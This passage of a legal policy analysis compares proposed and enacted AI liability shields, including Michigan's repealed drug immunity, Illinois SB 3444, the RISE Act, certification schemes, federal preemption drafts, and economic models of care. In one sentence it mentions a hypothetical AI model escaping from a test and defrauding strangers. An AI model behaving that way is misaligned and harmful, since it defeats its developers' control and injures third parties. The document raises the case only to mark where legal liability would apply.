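Lawmakers have proposed several laws since 2025 that would give AI developers a compliance defense. They differ in what the developer must do, which harms the defense covers, how strong it is, how the developer can lose it, and who updates the conditions. The most similar older law is a Michigan drug law that the state repealed in 2023.

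### Michigan's protection for approved drugs

In 1995 Michigan exempted drug makers and sellers from product liability for FDA-approved drugs. The Michigan Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 410* (2023), which repealed the exemption, reproduces its terms. A court could not find a drug defective if the FDA had approved it as safe and effective and the drug and its labeling matched that approval when they left the company's control. The Michigan Supreme Court called this "an absolute defense," as Sullivan (2019) notes.

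A company lost the protection if it did any of these things:

- It sold the drug after the FDA had ordered it off the market or withdrawn its approval.
- It intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that it had to give the FDA, and the FDA would have refused or withdrawn approval if it had known the truth.
- It bribed an FDA official to get or keep the approval.

The exception for fraud was hard to use. A plaintiff had to prove both that the company acted intentionally and that honest information would have changed the FDA's decision. In *Buckman*, the US Supreme Court had objected to lawsuits in which juries second-guess an agency in this way. Lesser violations did not remove the immunity. Sullivan describes a case in which the plaintiffs alleged breaches of the FDA's general rules on safety information after approval. The court considered this "procedural non-compliance" and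 left the immunity in place.

Supporters of the law argued in 1995 that lawsuits discouraged research, kept safer drugs off the market and raised insurance premiums, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024). The Federalist Society's *State-Level Protection for Good-Faith Pharmaceutical Manufacturers* (2006) defends the law by arguing that the FDA, not judges and juries, should decide whether a drug is safe. The Supreme Court later accepted a similar argument for medical devices in *Riegel*.

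Men who had grown breasts after taking the antipsychotic Risperdal shared in a settlement worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but courts dismissed the claims of men from Michigan under the law, even when they filed in another state. The law also blocked claims by state and local government. In *Attorney General v Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp* (2011), Michigan tried to recover Medicaid money it had spent on the painkiller Vioxx, which increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. The state alleged that Merck had misrepresented the drug's safety, but the court held that the immunity barred the suit because the FDA had approved Vioxx. In 2020 courts relied on the same law to dismiss opioid claims by the attorney general and by Monroe County.

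Michigan was the only state with such a law when its legislators voted to repeal it, by 30 to 8 in the Senate and 79 to 30 in the House (Broaddus, 2023). The repeal took effect on February 13, 2024, and did not revive claims for earlier injuries.

Opponents of the repeal had suggested replacing the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that an approved drug is safe. Michigan already had a similar presumption for products in general, and Michigan Legal Center's *MCL § 600.2946* shows that it survived. The manufacturer gets the presumption if the part of the product that allegedly caused the harm complied with a relevant federal or state safety standard, but violating such a standard creates no presumption of negligence. This reverses the usual American rule, under which a violation counts for more than compliance.

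The presumption also covers products other than drugs. If Michigan courts treated a chatbot as a product, the developer in the human-ratings example could probably claim the presumption, and the user would have to rebut it.

### Illinois SB 3444 and catastrophic harm

In February 2026 Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms," which it defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Such harm counted only if either the model caused or materially enabled the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

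To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol had to summarize the developer's tests, risk thresholds, precautions, cybersecurity and plans for monitoring the model. The bill set no minimum for any of these, so a developer could have met the condition by accurately describing weak tests. Developers could also redact trade secrets and proprietary information. Since the bill required a developer to follow its protocol only "prior to the release," a developer that later neglected its promised monitoring might have kept the protection.

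A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. If it already had a similar protocol, it could qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency test its models. Complying with another state's similar law would also have been enough.

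The protection did not apply if the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that was only careless would have owed nothing. Because the threshold was 100 victims, a careless developer could have owed less for a larger disaster. If its model helped someone make a chemical weapon and courts awarded $5 million for each death, it would have owed $495 million for 99 deaths but nothing for 100.

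Because the bill covered only catastrophes, it would not have affected the user in the human-ratings example or the families now suing OpenAI.

### OpenAI's reversal and the law that Illinois passed

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", and a spokesperson said the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology, according to PPC Land (2026). These reasons support common reporting rules but don't explain why victims of a catastrophe should lose their claims.

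Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's state government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Two law professors also criticized it. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, whereas the bill would require victims to show at least recklessness. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little. Weil has worked on bills in New York and Rhode Island that would make developers more liable.

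Cunningham soon conceded that it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief". In May, OpenAI disavowed that part of the bill too. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate, explaining that some people had taken the company's silence on the provision as an endorsement. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, which first reported the testimony, notes that the bill's sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI." That makes the company's explanation hard to accept, because liability protection was the bill's central provision.

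SB 3444 never reached a floor vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22.

Illinois instead passed SB 315, which requires third-party audits and which both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. Zimmermann (2026), in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it by early July. The law, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, covers catastrophic risks to more than 50 people and risks of more than $1 billion in property damage, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

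According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law creates civil penalties but no private right of action, so a victim cannot sue a developer simply for violating it. This protects developers much less than SB 3444 does, because such a clause does not by itself remove an ordinary negligence claim.

### The RISE Act and AI used by professionals

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act (*S. 2081*) in June 2025. The bill concerns much more common injuries than SB 3444 does. It would protect developers when a "learned professional," such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. It has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

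Before deployment, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, and keep both current. The model card describes the model's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. The model specification covers the instructions that shape the model's behavior. The developer would also have to tell professionals clearly about known limitations and ways the product can fail. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

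The immunity would be complete and would override state law, but it would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product can fail. If it missed the deadline and the delay caused an injury, it would lose its immunity for that injury.

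The case for the bill, set out in its findings, is that uncertainty about liability discourages professionals from adopting useful tools, and that professionals already have a duty to understand the tools they use, which they can do only if developers disclose enough. A doctor who has read an honest account of a model's weaknesses is often better placed than the developer to catch a particular mistake.

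This argument is weaker for errors that a doctor cannot detect. Suppose the doctor in the human-ratings example asks the model about a rare drug interaction and gets a confident, plausible and wrong answer. The doctor can learn from the model card that such errors occur, but not when. The injured patient could sue only the doctor, and would recover nothing if the doctor had acted reasonably. In the original example, the user consults the model without a professional, so the bill would not protect the developer.

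A model card must also be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers," so if every developer tests medical answers poorly, a card that covers them poorly might still qualify. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugboats, the court refused to let industry practice set the standard of care. The duty to update begins only when the developer discovers a failure, which gives developers no reason to look for one. The warning condition in *Boyle* has the same flaw.

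### Private certification in exchange for protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the government authorize competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models.

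The protection covers only misuse. Ball thinks the developer could and probably should be liable if a model escaped from a test and started defrauding strangers. A user who gets bad medical advice from the model has not misused it, so the user in the human-ratings example could still sue.

Ball's main argument is that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a phone scam can't sue the phone company. Negligence liability also depends on which harms a company could reasonably foresee. Because people can use intelligence for almost anything, Ball doubts that foreseeability would set any real limit on a developer's liability.

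Ball also objects to lawsuits on practical grounds. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety standards, and plaintiffs tend to sue the richest company involved, not the one most at fault. For example, Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese startup, used models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If a business deployed Manus and injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target whatever its share of the blame. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims, who receive roughly half the money awarded in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

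That last comparison supports a compensation fund more than a shield, because a shield alone pays victims nothing. The phone company analogy also has problems. Ball acknowledges that many providers of basic technologies are among the most heavily regulated companies in the country, and AI developers are not. A phone company also has little control over what callers say, but a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can often monitor how customers use it. Ball lists both among the precautions that certification should encourage.

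Certification also creates a conflict of interest. If developers can choose their certifier, a lenient one may attract more business. Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, but the protection would depend on how well the government supervises the certifiers.

California considered a similar exchange in SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, which gave civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model or application that a private organization had certified. The attorney general would choose these organizations. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes this "certification shield" as a defense to certain civil claims. The bill seems to have gone further than Ball's proposal because it was not limited to misuse.

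By May 2025, McNerney's bill offered only a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had used reasonable care, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The user in the human-ratings example could try to rebut that presumption, whereas immunity could have ended the case.

Legislators then rewrote the bill further. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) described a bill about a state commission on AI safety standards. LegiScan's *CA SB813* lists the final version as "Independent verification organizations" and records its passage on August 30, by 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) summarizes it as a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. Support had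 grown considerably since January, when seven senators voted against the bill.

Connecticut's legislature also approved a voluntary pilot program for independent verification organizations in 2026, Transformer reports.

### Texas's defense and the product liability bills

Texas enacted a compliance defense in 2025 as part of House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. Fryc explains that developers and deployers (companies that put an AI system to use) can use the defense if they comply with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or another recognized framework.

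The Texas defense probably does not protect a developer from a suit by an injured person. It is in section 552.105 of the act, which covers civil penalties the state attorney general can seek for violations of the act. In a private injury suit in Texas, compliance with the NIST framework would probably be only evidence of care, as it is elsewhere.

The defense makes sense for penalties because it gives companies a reason to manage risks systematically and some certainty about what the state expects. Such a general framework might let a company escape a penalty for a bad decision, but the state would lose only a fine, whereas a defense to injury suits would leave victims without compensation.

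Several bills from 2026 would give protection in private suits. Fryc groups together Illinois SB 3502 and SB 3590, Maryland HB 712 and Vermont H 792, which offer a safe harbor from product liability. Fryc listed all four as proposed legislation, not as enacted laws. A developer would have to test, evaluate and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and file a data sheet with the state attorney general. The data sheet would cover:

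- the system's intended uses;
- the sources and volume of its training data;
- the foreseeable risks that the developer identified and what it did about them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave.

Deployers would have less to do. They would need a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

Injured people would also gain from these bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (SB 3502, 2026) sets out product liability claims against AI developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and breach of an express warranty. This would weaken the argument OpenAI is making in California that a chatbot is a service and not a product. Supporters can fairly call the bill a compromise, because plaintiffs get a clear right to sue and careful developers get a way to avoid liability.

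The phrase "industry best practices" can keep the standard current, because legislators do not have to amend the statute when testing improves. But it also lets a small number of companies influence the standard that protects them. A court could reduce this problem by reading "best" literally and requiring the most effective practice in use, but developers would argue that the word means whatever most of them do.

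### Five ways in which the measures differ

The table shows SB 813 in its May 2025 version, since the legislature later rewrote the bill.

| Measure and status | What the company must do | Harms covered | Strength | What forfeits or defeats it | Who updates the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan drug law (repealed) | Match the FDA's approval | Injuries from approved drugs | Complete | Fraud on the FDA, bribery, or sale after withdrawal | The FDA |
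| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled in committee) | Publish a safety protocol and a report, and follow the protocol until release | Catastrophes | Complete | Intent or recklessness | Mostly the developer |
| RISE Act (not enacted) | Publish and update documents about the model | Errors in professional services | Complete, and overrides state law | Recklessness, willful misconduct, or harm from a late update | The developer, compared with its peers |
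| California SB 813 (later rewritten) | Obtain private certification | Harms from certified AI | Rebuttable presumption | Proof of carelessness | Private certifiers |
| Texas HB 149 (law) | Follow the NIST framework or a similar one | Violations of the act, probably not private injuries | Defense to penalties | Failure to follow the framework | NIST and other standards bodies |
| Product liability bills (proposed) | Test and audit the system, and file a data sheet | Product defects | Safe harbor | Failure to meet the conditions | Industry practice |

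Michigan's law was stricter than SB 3444 or the RISE Act in one respect. A drug maker received immunity only after the FDA had reviewed evidence that the drug was safe and effective. Under the two AI bills, a developer could get complete protection without anyone outside the company deciding that its model was safe. Under SB 3444, a developer could instead qualify by having a federal agency evaluate its model, but the model did not have to pass.

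### Protection that does not depend on the training method

Like the state laws on frontier models, none of these AI measures requires a particular training method. Most protect a developer that publishes documents, follows a general framework or submits to an audit. A developer could therefore adopt a safer method without breaking the law or losing its protection, so it could not argue, as generic drug makers did in *Mensing*, that the law prevented it from doing better.

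The developer would, however, be equally protected if it kept the old method. Suppose a state extended the conditions in SB 3444 to ordinary injuries. The developer in the human-ratings example publishes a protocol describing its training and its tests of medical answers, and follows it. The user can prove that a reasonable company would have switched to the newer method, but the claim fails because that proves only negligence, and the user would have to prove recklessness. The engineers' messages might be enough if the engineers discussed serious injuries and decided to ignore them, but probably not if the messages showed only that they knew of a better method.

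A shield would also change the evidence at trial. The parties would argue first about whether the developer published the right documents and followed its own protocol, not about whether the newer method was practical and would have prevented the injury. Courts can answer the compliance questions more easily and cheaply, but the answers are weak evidence of whether the model was reasonably safe.

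A shield that depends on following a published protocol gives developers a reason to promise less. If a company promises to have doctors review 10,000 medical answers before each release, it loses its protection if they review only 9,000. It would be much harder to show that a company had violated a promise of "appropriate medical testing." A legislature could prevent this by setting minimum contents for the protocol, but the more precise those requirements became, the more the law would resemble a rule about methods.

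Certification could have the same result. Under Ball's proposal, a private body would decide what the heightened standard of care requires. If it insisted on training with human ratings, a developer that switched to a better method could lose its certificate and its protection from lawsuits. Ball would address this with several competing bodies, so that the developer could apply to another one. That would help only if at least one had already accepted the new method.

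## Federal AI proposals and whether they would block injury suits

Congress could also protect AI developers by overriding state law, without writing a compliance defense. Most of the main federal AI proposals of 2026 would override some state law because their sponsors want a single national standard. Whether injured people could still sue depends on which state laws a proposal overrides. None of the proposals has become law.

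### AI statutes and tort claims

A state can pass an AI statute, such as California's SB 53, which state officials enforce with penalties. State courts can also apply ordinary tort law to an AI developer, as they would to any other company. A federal law that "preempts state AI laws" might override only the statute, or both the statute and tort law.

If Congress overrode only SB 53, California could no longer penalize a developer for failing to publish a safety framework. The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco would keep their negligence and product liability claims, because those rest on rules that apply to every industry.

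Preempting a state statute can still hurt plaintiffs indirectly, because they can no longer use a violation of it to establish negligence per se. A federal safety rule could fill the gap, since state courts often treat violations of federal rules the same way.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The bipartisan House proposals of 2026 are narrower than that pause.

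### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a bill for public comment. The draft, which has not been formally introduced, would apply many of the requirements in state frontier AI laws nationwide and make large developers hire federally licensed private auditors.

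Section 121 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), published by Trahan's office, would bar states from enforcing "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development includes everything a developer does to a model before making it available, from choosing training objectives to deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it.

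The words "law or regulation" probably do not cover tort claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man whose wife was killed by a boat propeller argued that the engine should have had a guard. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed. It thought "a law or regulation" in the federal boat safety statute most naturally meant statutes and regulations, not tort law.

The draft also has a savings clause, under which nothing in section 121 "abridges or alters any remedy existing under the common law of any State" and state laws of general applicability remain in force. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the clause is meant to preserve product liability claims.

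The user in the human-ratings example could therefore still sue. A state legislature could not require developers to adopt the newer training method, but a jury could find a developer negligent for not adopting it. Justice Breyer objected to this kind of result in *Lohr*. The draft's sponsors would presumably answer that a verdict compensates someone already injured, whereas a statute sets rules in advance for how every developer builds its models. But a large enough verdict would influence how developers train models in all 50 states, so the draft would not give them complete uniformity.

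The draft's effect on state statutes that create injury claims specifically against AI developers is less clear. Illinois bill SB 3502, for instance, would create product liability claims for defective AI design. A developer would argue that the bill regulates development. Supporters would answer that it concerns the sale of a defective product, and that the draft exempts state laws on activities at or after a model's release. The Future of Privacy Forum expects similar disputes over chatbot laws that require changes to how a company trains or tests a model before release.

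Some people opposed the draft because they thought it did too little. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions criticism from a safety group, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours.

### Immunity for auditors

The draft does block some private claims. Section 112 would make licensed auditors immune from suits over losses caused when a catastrophic risk of a model they audited materializes. The Office of Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the immunity more broadly than the text does, as covering "claims of loss from an AI model they have audited". The text would not protect an auditor from a user's claim over ordinary bad medical advice from the model, although an auditor hired to check for catastrophic risks might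 not owe that user any duty.

The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. It would be hard to use, for several reasons:

- The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary injury suit.
- An auditor that followed the act and the agency's rules, guidelines and recommendations could not, as a matter of law, have committed willful misconduct.
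- The plaintiff could not demand the auditor's documents until the auditor had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled on any such request.

This comes close to a complete compliance defense for auditors. Firms may be unwilling to do the work without it, since liability for a single catastrophe could bankrupt an auditor. But an auditor that cannot be sued for carelessness has less reason to look hard for problems, and the public would have to rely on the agency to revoke bad auditors' licenses.

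Developers get no such immunity. If Congress wrote detailed protection for auditors and none for developers, a court could reasonably infer that it meant developers to remain liable. A developer could still show a jury a favorable audit as evidence of care. Plaintiffs might benefit too, because auditors and large developers would have to keep the full reports and supporting materials for at least five years.

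### What the savings clause leaves open

The savings clause applies only to section 121. Sections 111 and 112, which contain the safety framework and audit requirements, have no such clause. A developer could therefore argue that a tort claim conflicts with those sections, or with a regulation that the Commerce Department issues under them. Even a savings clause that covered the whole act might not defeat this argument, since the Supreme Court found a conflict in *Geier* despite a savings clause.

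As the draft stands, the argument would probably fail. A developer could not claim impossibility, because the draft does not forbid it from taking more precautions than its framework promises. It could claim obstruction by citing section 121's finding that AI development requires "uniform Federal oversight". However, the same section preempts state regulation "specifically targeting" AI development, and general tort law does not target AI. *Sprietsma* also helps plaintiffs, because the Court held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards, made after studying them, did not block the suit.

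Commerce Department rules could change the answer. If the department let developers choose among several safety measures and explained that it wanted different developers to use different ones, a developer could rely on that explanation in court, as Honda did in *Geier*.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), describes it as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework. LegiScan's page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

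The preemption clause in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers fewer subjects than the June draft but describes state law more broadly. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that places new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits, and incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the clause targets laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315.

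The word "requirement" matters because the Supreme Court has held that it can include tort duties. The bill also drops the June draft's sentence about common-law remedies. It still preserves "generally applicable" laws and requirements that do not target AI developers, and ordinary negligence law fits that description. A plaintiff could also argue that negligence is not a new obligation. These are good arguments, but plaintiffs would not have needed them under the June draft.

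The change should not affect the user in the human-ratings example, because training methods are not on the list and bad medical advice to one person is not a catastrophic risk. It should not affect the teenage suicide cases either. The bill also lets states pass AI laws to protect minors, including from content that promotes self-harm.

Among plaintiffs, the victims of a catastrophe would have the most to lose. If terrorists used a model to make a chemical weapon, the victims could still claim that the developer should have trained the model to refuse. But they might have trouble claiming that the developer should have published tests showing that the model could help make such weapons, because publishing those tests would be a disclosure about catastrophic risk.

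The bill keeps the auditors' immunity. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. Such an order could conflict with state law. If the secretary forbade a developer to release a retrained version of a model, a jury could not hold the developer liable for failing to release it. But the secretary's failure to issue an order would not be a finding that the model was safe.

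### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations for Congress. Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that the framework calls for a national standard that would override state regulation of AI development. The framework also advises Congress not to let states hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully.

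If Congress enacted that recommendation, the law could bar some private claims outright. For example, if a criminal used an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim probably could not sue the developer. Ball proposes similar protection for certified developers, but would require them to meet a heightened standard of care in return. The White House recommendation, as Tran describes it, sets no such condition. It is therefore not a compliance defense, because it would protect careless developers as much as careful ones.

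Congress would also have to decide whether "liable" covers private damages or only penalties sought by the state.

The recommendation would not apply to the user in the human-ratings example, who asked a lawful question and was hurt by the answer. The suit over the Florida State University shooting is harder to classify. OpenAI could describe the shooting as a third party's crime, while the plaintiff could reply that the claim concerns a design that let the chatbot encourage the gunman. Tran thinks courts can probably handle such cases with existing rules on design defects and foreseeable misuse, but expects design and user conduct to become harder to separate as models adapt more to their users.

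Tran expects the immediate effect to be on state legislatures. A narrow duty, such as California's requirement that companion chatbots have a protocol for users in crisis, would probably survive. Developers could more easily challenge a broad duty to monitor users and adapt safeguards, on the ground that it makes them liable for what users do. Legislators might therefore pass only narrow laws.

Developers might already have a related defense in Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to Tran, as of April 2026 nobody had seriously raised it in a case about AI-generated text. A company that raised it might lose, and the court might also rule that a model's output is not speech, in which case the company would lose its First Amendment defense too. A federal rule on third-party use would give developers some of the same protection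 without that risk.

### The Senate talks and other proposals

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) discussed a bill in September 2026. Its terms are known only from press reports. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes reporting by Reuters, whose sources included Senate aides and a lobbyist. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

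None of these reports establishes whether the proposals would block injury suits. A federal duty of care could help plaintiffs if Congress let them sue for violations, or if state courts accepted a violation as proof of negligence, but it could hurt them if Congress made it the only duty of care developers owed. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a version in which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps. This government enforcement would not compensate anyone.

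In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29 and doubted that the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released a draft on October 7 that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a separate framework on catastrophic risks.

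Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed another national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The goal of a national framework does not by itself determine whether the bill would preserve injury suits, as the June draft does, or end them.

| Proposal | Basis | State AI statutes | Private injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework (March) | Published recommendations | Overrides those that regulate development | Bars claims over third parties' unlawful use |
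| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Published text | Overrides those aimed at development, for three years | Preserves them, except most claims against auditors over catastrophes |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Published text | Overrides those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Preserves them through general wording, with the same exception |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Press reports only | Overrides them | Unknown |
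| House Democratic draft (October) | Press reports only | Unknown | Makes them easier to bring |

### Adding a required training method

None of these proposals is known to require a particular training method. The exact standard in the human-ratings example forbids developers to change methods without permission. If Congress added that standard, would the injured user lose as completely as the patient in *Riegel*, whose claims failed because the FDA had approved the device?

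Under the June draft, conflict preemption would probably defeat the user's claims, though the preemption clause would not. The developer would argue, as generic drug makers did in *Mensing*, that it could not lawfully have switched methods. The savings clause would not defeat that argument, because it limits only section 121 and the training rule would be in a different section. The user would probably lose the negligence and design claims, despite the sponsors' assurance that product liability survives. The FRONTIER Act would lead to the same result.

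Without such a rule, the audits in these two proposals would not have the effect of FDA approval. The auditor does make a similar judgment, assessing whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. But the auditor is a private company, the developer does not need its approval before every change, and a finding about weapons or loss of control does not cover medical advice.

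The Senate negotiators' plan could come closest to *Riegel*, depending on how they write it. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If developers needed the government's permission before releasing any advanced model, and again before changing how they trained it, the system would closely resemble premarket approval. A clause that overrode state "requirements" would then probably defeat the user's design claim. A power to block models gives much weaker grounds for preemption, because the government might leave a model alone without examining it.

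The House Democratic draft could have the opposite effect if it created a federal right to sue, because preemption displaces only state law.

A pending vehicle-safety bill shows how Congress could go further than *Riegel*. The House version of the *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026*, which Obernolte co-sponsors, would prohibit common-law liability for failing to build a vehicle that exceeds federal safety standards. Senator Lummis, who wrote the RISE Act, co-sponsors the Senate version. If Congress used the same wording for AI, the user would lose the negligence and design claims even if the federal standard were only a minimum and the developer could have added the newer method at any time without permission.

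## Whether a shield removes the reason to exceed the rule

Critics of liability shields worry that protected AI developers would do no more than the rule requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even conditional shields, which protect a company only if it follows certain rules, would weaken its incentive to exceed those rules and could "ossify" safety practices while the field is still young.

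The argument has four premises:

1. The threat of paying damages makes developers more careful.
2. A required training method falls behind better ones.
3. The shield protects a developer that does only what the rule requires.
4. Nothing else gives the developer enough reason to do more.

If all four are true, the developer in the human-ratings example has no financial reason to adopt the newer method. None is always true, and economic models help show when each holds.

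### Two models of liability and regulation

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, which appeared in a journal the next year, describes a firm that must decide how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), and an accident causes harm of h. The best outcome for society minimizes the sum of the two costs:

x + p(x)h

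A firm that always paid for the harm it caused would minimize the same sum. In practice, victims sue only some of the time, with probability q, and a firm cannot pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimizes

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If q is low, or if the firm's assets are small compared with the harm, the firm spends too little on care.

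A regulator doesn't know how much harm each firm could do, so it sets one standard for all. That standard is too strict for some firms and too lenient for the most dangerous ones. Liability can correct part of this error because it gives the firms that could do the most harm the most reason to exceed the standard.

In Shavell's numerical example, an accident causes between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the firm. Without liability, the best standard requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms are also liable, have assets of $80,000 and face a 90 percent chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70. Every firm that could cause more than about $13,000 of harm then chooses to spend more than $70. But if firms have assets of only $60,000 and face a 50 percent chance of being sued, liability is too weak to make any of them exceed the standard, and the best standard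 is again $86.12.

A complete shield is equivalent to setting q to zero for every firm that complies, so no firm has a reason to exceed the standard, however much harm it could cause. Shavell's model of joint use assumes no such shield, in line with the general legal rule that compliance does not make a firm immune from liability.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, which appeared in a journal in 1990, assume that firms can pay and that victims always sue. Their firm has a different problem, which is that it doesn't know how much care a court will demand. It minimizes

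C(x) + A(x)R(x)

where C(x) is the cost of care, A(x) is the expected cost of accidents, and R(x) is the probability that a court will find the firm's care inadequate. Additional care helps the firm in two ways, by reducing the harm and by making it less likely that the firm will lose in court.

A firm that has a fairly good idea of what courts require tends to take too much care, as a margin of safety, while a firm that is very unsure takes too little, because a bit more care hardly changes its chance of being held liable. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with this kind of uncertainty, and AI is probably another. A minimum standard helps by leading such a firm to take more care, because it knows a court will not accept less.

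Kolstad and colleagues also find that the best standard is lower than the ideal level of care if firms also face liability, and that it should equal the ideal only if they don't. A shield therefore requires the regulator to set the rule at the right level and keep it there, because liability would no longer partly make up for a rule that is somewhat too lenient.

### A developer's choice between two methods

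Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's model could cause an accident that does $1 billion of harm. Under the required training method, the risk is 2 percent a year, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. A newer method costs $5 million more a year and lowers the risk to 0.5 percent, which reduces the expected harm to $5 million. The developer ought to switch, because spending $5 million would prevent $15 million of expected harm.

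The table shows what the developer expects to pay each year, counting the extra cost of the newer method and any damages.

| Legal position | Keeps the required method | Switches | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $20 million | $10 million | Switches |
| Full shield for both methods | $0 | $5 million | Stays |
| Full shield, lost by switching | $0 | $10 million | Stays |
| Victims recover with probability q under either method | $20 million × q | $5 million + $5 million × q | Switches if q is more than one third |
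| Victims recover with probability q under the required method, and always under the newer one | $20 million × q | $10 million | Switches if q is more than one half |

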